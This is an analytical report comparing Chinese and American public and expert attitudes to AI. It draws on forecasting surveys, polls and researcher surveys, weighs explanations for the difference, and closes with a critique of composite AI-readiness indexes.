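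But the experts also thought serious harm more likely than the public did. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

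Experts can be both more hopeful and more afraid than the public because they expect AI to do more, both good and bad. In the panel's first surveys, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. (Stanford HAI gives the expert figure as 80% in one place, but its chart and the panel's paper give 18%.) In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, around 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

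Different questions may explain why the public's 35% looks odd beside polls in which most Americans say AI could destroy humanity. A poll respondent can call extinction a "moderate risk" without giving a number, and might mean a 5% chance. Panel members give a number and written reasons. The members of the public on the panel also took part in earlier studies that demanded a lot of effort, so they may think about such questions more carefully than most people.

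Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a far larger catastrophe, one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, depend on how fast AI advances. The median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not give the public's figures, so it is unclear whether experts are also more worried than the public about the worst outcomes.

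The experts' forecasts of AI progress may be too cautious. In April 2026, the best model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this task length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. If experts underestimate how quickly AI improves, they may also underestimate the resulting benefits and dangers.

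### Where experts expect the gains and losses

Medicine is one reason experts are so hopeful about AI. The panel's next survey, in June and July 2026, asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but predicted a smaller difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. Some experts doubted that new drugs would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems contribute to many of these deaths.

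The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. All three groups put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at about 60%. Yet the economists expected growth and employment to stay close to their historical trends. They foresaw a large change only if AI advanced rapidly, which they gave a 14% chance. In that case, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs.

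Economists and the public disagree most about remedies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Universal basic income was less divisive, with support from 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of economists. The economists preferred retraining, which 71.8% supported. The paper also finds that experts disagree with each other mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive, so an expert who isn't worried about jobs may still expect AI to become highly capable.

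### Surveys of AI researchers

A global survey of AI researchers could in principle compare those working in China with those working in the United States. In the best-known such survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues recruited 2,778 people who had contributed to major AI conferences and journals. Among other things, they asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

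O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking such questions treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and leaves no room for other concerns. In a larger survey in June and July 2024, they asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

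That figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with another 4.0%. Adding it to existential risk gives 7.4%, about as much as jobs, or slightly less if some answers were counted in both categories. Researchers also gave only their top worry, so the figure leaves out anyone who takes extinction seriously but fears disinformation more. The result is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking, but it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss it.

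The researchers were more positive about AI than the British public, whom the Office for National Statistics had surveyed in 2023. Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. As in the American surveys, experts differed from the public more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers.

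O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of the respondents who named their country, a quarter worked in the United States and 8% worked in China, which would be about 300 people in China. The paper gives no separate results for China. The survey was available only in English, and everyone invited had published in English, so the respondents in China may not be typical of Chinese researchers.

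Another international study shows how much expert estimates of risk can vary with the method. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If these risks were independent of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be:

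1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> = 85%

If the risks all tended to strike together, the chance of a catastrophe could be as low as 10%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies a chance of only about 15% by 2031. The two studies define the harm differently. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the Delphi team's summary, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The last criterion is hard to define precisely and may explain some of the higher estimates.

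### Do Chinese experts worry more than their public?

People often claim that Chinese experts worry more about AI than the Chinese public does, while American experts worry less than the American public does. The table compares the evidence for different risks.

| Subject | Experts and public in China | Experts and public in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Both worried, but no shared question | Experts less worried |
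| Economy and medicine | No survey of experts | Experts more hopeful |
| Harm to personal relationships | No survey of experts | About equally worried |
| A major disaster caused by AI | No comparable figures | Experts think it more likely |
| Loss of control or extinction | Warnings from some experts, and a 2024 poll of elite students | No shared question |

The claim that American experts are less worried about AI is right about jobs, the economy and medicine, but wrong about major disasters, at least in the newest survey. They expect more good from AI, but also more serious accidents and attacks.

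There is no direct evidence that Chinese experts worry more than the public about any AI risk, and on jobs the public may have become worried first. In early 2024, Sheehan's participants still ranked job losses second to last. He says fear of job losses has since spread from ordinary people to policy specialists and apparently to senior officials. About half of Chinese workers now say in polls that AI is likely to replace their job within five years.

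The claim is most plausible for loss of control. Zheng Nanning and Zeng Yi have warned about it, while only 17% of the elite students whom Corvino and Li surveyed agreed that AI could threaten the human race. But this compares the most outspoken Chinese scientists with the average student, whereas the American half of the claim is based on the average answer of a thousand AI professionals. American experts would look alarmed too if we judged them by their most outspoken members, some of whom signed the same Shanghai statement. In a similar survey of Chinese AI professionals, many might turn out to be as calm as the students.

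An easy first step in testing the claim would be to look at the answers of the roughly 300 researchers in China who took part in the 2024 survey. A proper test would also require asking a random sample of the Chinese public the same questions in Chinese.

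## Why attitudes differ

People in India, Indonesia, Thailand and South Korea are nearly as excited about AI as people in China, although these countries have very different politics and histories. Explanations that apply only to China therefore can't be the main reason for the excitement there. But they may help to explain why so few people in China say that AI makes them nervous, which sets the country apart in Asia more than its excitement does.

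Writers usually attribute Chinese attitudes to one or more of seven causes: decades of growth that brought new technology, trust in the government, everyday use of AI, state promotion and censorship, the job market, fear of falling behind, and national pride or culture. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and essays, because pollsters rarely ask people why they feel as they do.

The gap in attitudes between China and the United States was almost as wide in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, as it is now. Recent events, such as the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, therefore did not create the gap, though they may have helped sustain it.

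### Growth within living memory

Many Chinese scholars, investors and entrepreneurs say that people in China are used to groundbreaking change because the country modernised so quickly, according to *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The technology writer Afra Wang gives the example of her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time, and now shops on her phone while delivery drones fly over her flat. The researcher Zilan Qian points out in Asterisk that China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and 50,000 km of it in 2025. Many people also went from cash to mobile payments without ever holding a bank card.

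People who have seen life improve alongside new technology may expect the same of AI. Edelman's Trust Barometer (2026), an online survey of 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, provides some evidence. In China, 56% expected the next generation to be better off than people are today, compared with 21% in the United States, 14% in Britain, 8% in Germany and 6% in France.

But the Chinese figure had fallen by 13 points in a year, while excitement about AI products hardly moved, from 84% in the 2025 Ipsos survey, according to the statistics website FlowingData, to 83% in spring 2026. Hope for the next generation also does not explain differences within the West. Americans are more hopeful than the British, Germans and French, yet Pew found that Americans were the most likely of the four to be mainly concerned about AI.

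Attitudes to AI may depend more on the economic growth people remember than on the growth they expect. Only 23% of South Koreans expect the next generation to be better off, about the same as in the United States, but 74% are excited about AI products. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime, so its people may associate technology with progress for the same reasons as the Chinese. Ireland does not fit this explanation. It also grew rich within living memory, partly because of foreign technology companies, but only 24% of its people trusted AI in an earlier Edelman survey. That was the lowest figure of any country surveyed, according to the technology news site Slashdot.

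### Trust that the government will step in

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, thinks people in China are confident that the government will step in if something goes wrong. He thinks Americans believe that weak oversight could let big companies escape accountability unless insiders speak out. *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, which quotes Su, also reports an Edelman survey in which 86% of people in China trusted their own government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. The Star reports that some Chinese parents say they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow the models to produce anything harmful.

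List experiments suggest that direct questions overstate trust in China's central government by 14 to 25 percentage points, but even the lowest corrected figure, 61%, is far above the American one. So the difference in trust is probably real, but it is harder to tell whether it affects how people see AI.

Several comparisons suggest that trust in government to regulate AI might help explain why attitudes differ. According to Stanford HAI, people in Southeast Asian countries are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Pew's results for four Western countries also fit this pattern fairly well. Germans had the most trust in their own country to regulate AI and were the least likely to be mainly concerned about it, while Americans had the least trust and the most concern. Britain and France fell in between, but the one with more trust also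 had more concern.

Trust in government does not seem to make people less nervous about AI. Singaporeans had the most trust in their government to regulate AI in the 2025 Ipsos survey, yet 58% said AI products make them nervous. In India, 65% trusted the government to regulate AI, 65% were excited and 66% were nervous, according to Apeejay News's report on the same survey. Su's explanation would lead us to expect less nervousness in both countries, because people who count on the state to protect them have less reason to be nervous.

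Party differences in the United States suggest that trust in the country to regulate AI does not strongly shape people's view of the technology. In 2025, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. But in an earlier Edelman survey, whose results Slashdot lists, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to trust AI itself (38% to 34%).

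Attitudes may also differ because people in China express more trust in everything. Edelman found that 90% of people in China trusted global companies headquartered there and, on average, 73% trusted those from other countries. Americans trusted their own country's companies less (60%) than people in China trusted foreign ones. A person who trusts foreign companies, the media and the government may trust AI for the same general reasons, without having thought about whether regulators would intervene.

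### AI in everyday life

Another explanation is that people in China like AI because they use it and find it helpful. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities. Technology companies offer medical chatbots that let patients avoid queuing at the hospital, and have added AI assistants to popular map and shopping apps. The Star quotes Bai Guo of the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai, who thinks people feel positive because AI already helps them with many things, while unemployment and inequality still seem remote.

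Low prices and competition help these products spread. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and even luxury cars to attract users. Lavender Au, a British writer in Beijing, reports in a Guardian essay that ByteDance's assistant Doubao had 419 million monthly users in China in September 2026, and DeepSeek had about 123 million. She writes that acquaintances there are more likely to ask which chatbot she uses than whether AI will kill everyone.

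The government promotes this approach through AI Plus, which aims for an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Qian told PBS News that this government effort to spread AI through the economy is specific to China and may bring AI into different fields faster than elsewhere. Officials seem to have expected the provinces to pursue the plan too eagerly. Fortune (2025) reported that days after the plan came out, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and told provinces to build on their own strengths.

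AI Plus can't have caused the gap, because Ipsos first found it three years before AI Plus began. It's also unclear whether everyday use makes people like AI, since people who already like a technology are more willing to try it. And use alone doesn't produce excitement, since more than half of Americans use AI at least weekly but only a third find AI products exciting.

People can be enthusiastic about AI without much exposure to it, as in India. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, compared with around half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan. Yet few Indians were mainly concerned about it. Many may not have heard enough to worry, which is nearly the opposite of Bai's explanation for China.

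Exposure can also be unwelcome. One of Au's friends, who was renovating a kitchen, complained that every appliance now has AI in it and that nobody can opt out any more. AI made more than 90% of the roughly 430,000 micro-dramas (very short serials for phones) that came out in China in the first eight months of 2026. Qian writes in *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* that these dramas are hugely popular but that the Chinese media routinely call them brainless and shoddy. A person who watches them every evening could count as a frequent AI user and still think poorly of what AI produces.

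### Promotion, censorship and weak outlets for complaint

The Chinese state can influence what people hear about AI. Officials present it as an answer to problems such as unequal health care and an ageing workforce. When crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention online, censors removed posts about them, according to The Star. State media also compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines two centuries ago.

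Opponents of AI have fewer ways to organise in China. In the West, unions are among AI's most vocal critics. China has roughly 300 million union members on paper, but all legal unions belong to a federation that the Communist Party controls, and the authorities jailed people after workers tried to organise independently in Shenzhen in 2018. The sociologist Eli Friedman told ChinaTalk that the state expects the federation to represent workers without confronting management or leading a strike. The federation also has to support the party's policy of adopting AI.

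Institutions such as land ownership can limit opposition to data centres. They have become a major complaint about AI in the United States, where a homeowner can go to court or refuse to sell land. In Chinese cities the state owns the land, and in the countryside the village owns it collectively, so one unhappy neighbour has little power. A student who interviewed people in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, found them indifferent rather than hostile. However, the United States is building many more AI data centres than China, so Americans may have more to object to.

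Censorship can't fully explain the difference in attitudes, because bad news about AI does reach people in China. Jokes about AI replacing workers regularly go viral. ChinaTalk found that state media increasingly treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government instead of mocking it. In October 2026, three state-affiliated newspapers responded to a viral claim that China wastes half its AI computing power on entertainment, which suggests that censors don't remove all criticism of Chinese AI.

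In the September video *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, suggests that the optimism comes from practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Foreign journalists hear much the same first and third reasons from Chinese interviewees. The claim about the law is harder to assess. Few people anywhere know much about AI regulation, so believing that safeguards exist could reassure them as much as the safeguards themselves. Xinhua does not mention censorship or the lack of independent unions, as one would expect from a state agency.

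The American public hears a different message, partly from the AI industry itself. Au notes that chief executives in the English-speaking world discuss the chance of an existential disaster, with estimates from 0.5% to 25%. DeepSeek's chief executive talks instead about monopolies over computing power, the distorting influence of capital and destructive competition. This difference could help explain why Americans are more nervous, although the gap already existed in 2022, before most of the warnings reached a wide audience.

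### Jobs and the prospects of the young

Economic structure might give Chinese workers less reason to fear AI. Today's AI mainly threatens desk jobs, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that need physical presence or manual skill, compared with 47% in the United States. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the estimate is rough. Most of these Chinese workers are in agriculture, which employs 22.2% of the workforce, or industry, which employs 29%. Others are in service jobs, such as cooks and couriers. Some desk workers are also fairly safe, because about 50 million people in China are on some kind of government-funded payroll and many of them have near-permanent posts.

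China's larger share of secure physical jobs is a weak explanation for the difference in attitudes, because most AI polls in China reach mainly educated city residents, who are more likely to work at a desk. It also contradicts the polls, in which Chinese workers are about twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to replace their job. More secure physical jobs should make them less likely to expect this.

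Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese*, argues that young Americans and young Chinese have fundamentally different economic outlooks and job prospects. Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, cites a Harvard poll in which 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. In a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, the share worried about AI taking jobs had fallen from 60.5% to 39.4%. The most common worry in that survey, at 45.8%, was that people who rely too much on AI will lose their abilities.

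Other evidence from China is much less positive. According to ChinaTalk, a September 2025 Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users found that nearly 80% worried about AI making their professional skills less valuable. Younger respondents were more anxious about their occupations. These results make it hard to believe that young people in China feel secure, though they don't strictly conflict with Wei's, because a skill can lose value without its owner losing a job.

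Young Chinese people are more than twice as likely as young Americans to trust AI, though their job market gives them little reason to. In 2026, writers put youth unemployment in China at between 17% and 19%. Chinese households also spend 17.1% of their annual income on education, the highest share in the world, largely in the hope that their children will get good desk jobs.

Some young Chinese professionals seem to be taking up AI partly because the job market is bad. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a New York Magazine article, describes ten professionals in their twenties who met in a living room outside Hangzhou to learn how to build websites and apps with AI. They first had to get around OpenAI's block on Chinese users. Many such people call themselves one-person companies, and the writer's friend describes them as overeducated and barely able to pay the rent. Their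 interest in AI comes as much from a lack of alternatives as from confidence in the future.

That attitude may not last. One speaker at a Chatham House discussion of China's economy thought jobs for people aged 18 to 24 could soon reach a critical point and that a backlash against AI was possible.

### The last bus

Zilan Qian makes the most developed argument against taking Chinese enthusiasm for AI at face value. In Asterisk, she traces that enthusiasm to the late 1990s, when the state stopped supporting many of its enterprises. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The industrial northeast suffered most, and in Shenyang's Tiexi district half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. State enterprises had usually provided housing, medical care, schools and pensions as well as wages, so workers lost most of their way of life along with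 their income.

The government offered retraining, tax breaks and living allowances, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As some people became rich while others fell into poverty, many came to believe that those who failed had only themselves to blame. Officials encouraged this belief by presenting the reforms as inevitable and telling people to seize new opportunities.

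The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Qian argues that people in China have treated one trend after another as the last bus, first learning English and then learning to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their devices, even though the state had warned several times about its security risks.

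On this reading, someone might tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because it seems too important to miss, as English once did. That person might also accept that some workers will suffer for the good of the country. Qian doesn't deny that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, especially among people who did well out of the 1990s, but she objects that the usual poll questions can't separate enthusiasm from fear of being left out.

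In polls, people in China are more likely than Americans to expect AI to take their job but less likely to say that AI makes them nervous. They may see little point in dwelling on their nerves if they believe that adapting is the only option. Selena Guo, a researcher at the advisory firm China Policy, made a similar point to ChinaTalk. Guo thinks most people fear that someone who knows how to use OpenClaw will get the job instead of them, so AI anxiety makes them compete with each other rather than demand political change.

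Poor people in China are much less likely than poor Americans to expect AI to leave them behind. This seems to go against Qian's argument, since we might expect the opposite if the fear of missing the bus were especially strong in China. But the result does not refute the argument, because people who have hurried to learn AI may feel they have already caught it.

This flexibility is a weakness, because the argument can fit almost any answer. People who say they are excited may be hiding fear, and fear also supports the argument. Researchers could test it better by comparing people whose parents lost state jobs in the 1990s with people whose parents did not, or the northeast with the Pearl River Delta. They could also ask people whether they would still use AI if their colleagues didn't. No such surveys seem to exist yet. A 51-year-old from Liaoning, one of the provinces that the layoffs hit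 hardest, told CNN that everyone he knew was either talking about AI or already using it. His remark could reflect enthusiasm or the pressure that Qian describes.

Other countries complicate the historical part of the argument. India did not have China's mass layoffs, yet it is almost as excited about AI. Much of eastern Europe lost many state jobs in the 1990s, but Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that people in Europe are on average more likely to be nervous about AI. Upheaval may lead to excitement about AI only when a long boom follows, but that is a different and looser claim.

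### National pride and ideas about machines

For many people in China, competing with the United States on AI is a source of pride. Nationalists celebrated online when DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could compete with the leading AI companies. After ByteDance released the video generator Seedance 2.0, a hashtag about foreigners' high praise for it became a leading trend on Chinese social media. Qian connects this pride with the history that every Chinese pupil has to learn, in which technology keeps the nation safe and foreign powers humiliated China after the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution.

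The pride comes with a fear of falling behind. The viral claim about entertainment revived a saying, which goes back to a 1933 essay by the writer Lu Xun, that the West uses gunpowder to make weapons while China uses it to make fireworks.

Pride is easy to observe but hard to link to poll answers. If people in China had exceptional faith in their own technology companies, we would expect them to trust Chinese companies over foreign ones by an unusually large margin. Edelman found a margin of 17 points in China, compared with 16 in the United States and 29 in both Germany and Japan. The questions covered global companies in general, not just AI companies, but the results don't suggest that patriotism affects trust unusually strongly in China. Pride in leading domestic AI companies also can't explain enthusiasm in Indonesia or Thailand, which have none.

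Another explanation is that people from different cultures want different things from AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to imagine their ideal AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it than European Americans did. They were also more open to AI that could influence people. The researchers link these preferences to a view of the self as part of its surroundings, whereas European Americans more often see the individual as separate from the environment and in control of it.

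If that is right, an AI system that acts on its own initiative might seem less threatening in China. But preferences about an ideal AI are different from opinions of existing AI, and Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. African American respondents resembled Chinese respondents in some ways and European Americans in others, so treating the United States as a single culture is too crude. No one has shown that these preferences explain why excitement about AI differs between countries.

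### Comparing other countries

The next table compares excitement about AI products in the 2026 Ipsos survey with two results from Edelman. The trust score is the average share of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The Edelman questions don't mention AI, so they are better for explaining why attitudes differ than a question about AI's effect on the economy.

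| Country | Excited about AI products (%) | Average trust in institutions (%) | Next generation will be better off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 80 | 56 |
| India | 79 | 74 | 53 |
| Thailand | 77 | 65 | 36 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 73 | 56 |
| South Korea | 74 | 46 | 23 |
| United States | 33 | 47 | 21 |

South Korea is the only country in the table that doesn't fit the explanation that trust and economic hope produce enthusiasm for AI. South Koreans are as distrustful and pessimistic as Americans, and more of them fear losing their job to AI, but their excitement is 41 points higher. A habit of agreeing with statements can't fully explain this, because South Koreans were also the least concerned in Pew's survey, which made people choose between answers.

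The table also shows that enthusiasm for AI does not require an authoritarian government. India, Indonesia and South Korea hold competitive elections, and South Korea has strong independent unions. China's censorship, AI Plus and the layoffs of the 1990s may add to enthusiasm there, but four other countries reach nearly the same level without them.

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to economic expectations, noting that the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people think AI will help their economy. The link is plausible, but someone who likes AI will probably also expect it to be good for the economy, so the two answers may reflect one opinion. People in richer countries might also want to protect what they have, while people in poorer ones have more to gain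 from change. South Korea doesn't fit this idea well either.

Trust in AI seems to be lower in richer countries but higher among richer people. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* reports an Edelman survey that found more trust in much of the developing world than in the United States. India (77%), Nigeria (76%) and Thailand (73%) were slightly ahead of China (72%). Yet across the survey, 51% of people with high incomes trusted AI, compared with 36% of those with low incomes. Personal poverty therefore doesn't explain the higher trust in developing countries. Something about living in a fast-changing country may matter more, or the online samples in poorer countries may contain too many well-off people.

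The same survey suggests that trust in institutions does not fully explain trust in AI. In Edelman's 2025 results, average trust in institutions was 8 points lower in the Netherlands (57%) than in Nigeria (65%), but trust in AI was 47 points lower, at 29%. Among the seven countries with the least trust in AI, those with more trust in institutions did not trust AI more.

Five of those seven are English-speaking: Ireland, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. This matches the Ipsos finding that people in rich English-speaking countries are more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. People in these countries and in Western Europe are also more likely to disagree that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental harm. The English-speaking countries share much of their news and entertainment, so the same warnings about AI may reach all of them, but nobody has shown that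 this causes the difference in attitudes. Language alone isn't the cause, because the other two countries are Germany and the Netherlands, and English is an official language in India and Nigeria, where people trust AI far more.

People in Thailand and India are about as excited about AI as people in China but much more nervous, so China's low nervousness needs a separate explanation. Explanations specific to China are more plausible here, since censorship, confidence in the state and a belief that adapting is the only option could each lower reported nervousness. But part of the difference may come from who answers the polls.

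The comparison best supports remembered growth as a reason for excitement, though Ireland shows that it isn't enough. Trust in institutions often accompanies excitement, but South Korea and the Netherlands make it doubtful that one causes the other. Everyday use probably reinforces an existing positive view. The arguments from economic structure and from young people's job prospects are weak, because Chinese workers expect more disruption than Americans do. Qian's argument, the effect of censorship on private opinion, and the role of pride and culture remain conjecture until someone collects evidence from individuals that could disprove them.

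## Indexes that rank countries by readiness

Indexes of how well countries can use AI put the United States well ahead of China. The two indexes that come closest to measuring readiness for AI's risks put both countries near the top, with the United States higher in one and China higher in the other. Their scores are weak evidence of how either government would cope with an emergency, because they mostly reflect laws, institutions, research papers and signatures on declarations.

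### How a composite index works

A composite index is a single score that its makers get by scaling, weighting and adding up many indicators. They first choose the indicators, such as the number of data centres in a country. Since indicators come in different units, they then put each one on a common scale, often with this formula:

scaled score = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the countries covered. The lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 1. Finally, the makers multiply each scaled score by a weight for how much that indicator matters, and add up the results. The weights sum to 1.

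The table applies these steps to two invented countries, Arvania and Belmora. In this example, the number of data centres runs from 10 in the lowest country to 210 in the highest, and the number of government staff who test AI for safety runs from 0 to 400.

| | Arvania | Belmora |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 170 | 90 |
| Scaled score for computing | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Safety staff | 120 | 280 |
| Scaled score for safety institutions | 0.30 | 0.70 |
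| Total if computing counts for 70% and safety for 30% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Total if computing counts for 30% and safety for 70% | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Arvania leads with the first set of weights and Belmora with the second. They tie when each indicator counts for half. Only the weights change, so the order depends on how much the index's makers think safety institutions matter compared with computing.

Scaling can also reverse a ranking. Suppose computing counts for 60% and safety for 40%, so that Arvania leads Belmora by 0.60 to 0.52. If a country with 410 data centres then joins the index, the maximum rises and every other country's computing score halves. Belmora now leads by 0.40 to 0.36, although neither country has changed.

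Adding up the scores also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. With the first set of weights, a country with the most data centres and no safety staff would score 0.70 and rank above both Arvania and Belmora. Published indexes combine dozens of indicators, so readers can't easily spot such effects. For this reason, a ten-step checklist from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre includes a check of how robust the results are. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) follows this checklist.

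### Indexes of adoption readiness

The latest Government AI Readiness Index, for 2025, covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). It measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, a wider scope than in earlier editions, which measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The index, produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights, has six pillars, each scored out of 100.

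| Pillar | US | France | Britain | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity (a national AI policy with resources behind it) | 92.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| AI infrastructure (computing power and data) | 91.8 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Governance (principles, rules and compliance) | 82.5 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| Public sector adoption (AI and digital services in government) | 92.9 | 97.2 | 68.9 | 82.9 | 49.0 |
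| Development and diffusion (industry, skills and research) | 88.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| Resilience (handling of social, economic and security risks) | 78.3 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| Total | 88.36 | 80.81 | 77.75 | 76.78 | 76.27 |
| Rank among 195 countries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The German and Chinese totals are calculated from the pillar scores, using weights of 25% each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. These weights reproduce the published totals for the other three countries.

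More than half of the 12-point gap between the United States and China comes from public sector adoption. If China scored as high as the United States on that pillar, it would rank second. China is ahead on governance, and the two countries are within a point of each other on resilience, the pillar closest to risk readiness. Resilience makes up only a tenth of the total score, so the index mainly measures adoption readiness.

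Iida and colleagues believe their index understates China's position because the Chinese government reveals little about its AI projects, outsiders have little access to data on how it uses AI, and Chinese technology operates largely apart from Western platforms. China's low score for public sector adoption may therefore be partly due to missing information.

Small differences in rank mean little in this index. Less than one point separates the Netherlands in fourth place from China in eighth. If all six pillars had equal weight, China would fall to 12th, behind countries such as Denmark, Australia and Spain.

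The first version of the 2025 results also contained errors. Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* that China ranked sixth in December 2025, with 75.55 points. The corrected version of January 2026 raised China's score slightly but put it eighth, and moved the Philippines from 49th to 43rd. China had ranked 23rd in the 2024 edition, and part of its rise may come from the new question and pillars.

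The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries. According to Mandon's *Beyond the AI Divide* (2025), it gives equal weight to four pillars, which range from digital infrastructure to regulation and ethics. The index does not measure who invents AI, and this omission favours small, rich, well-run countries over China. China scores 0.635, well below the American 0.771. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a review of seven indexes by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, reports that Estonia ranked fifth on the IMF index. The review's figures imply that the United States was in the top four and China was no lower than 33rd.

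Mandon, an economist at the World Bank, chose the IMF index over the Oxford one because a multilateral institution faces more scrutiny than a private consultancy. He also compared each country's score with the one predicted from its exports and research. China scored higher than predicted, so its moderate score does not mean that it has managed its resources badly. However, the IMF scores describe 2023, before AI Plus and the success of DeepSeek. Newer rankings include the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026), which the Swiss business school IMD published in November as part of its work on competitiveness.

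### The AGILE Index

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), produced in Beijing, is the most detailed attempt to rank countries by how they govern AI. It scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars.

| Pillar | Dimensions | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 3 | 9 | Research, patents, data centres, supercomputers, investment |
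| AI governance environment | 2 | 4 | Reported AI incidents, general quality of government, digital and sustainable development |
| AI governance instruments | 7 | 13 | Strategy, governing bodies, principles, impact assessments, standards, laws, international participation |
| AI governance effectiveness | 5 | 17 | Public understanding, attitudes to AI, inclusion, open models and data, research on governance and safety |

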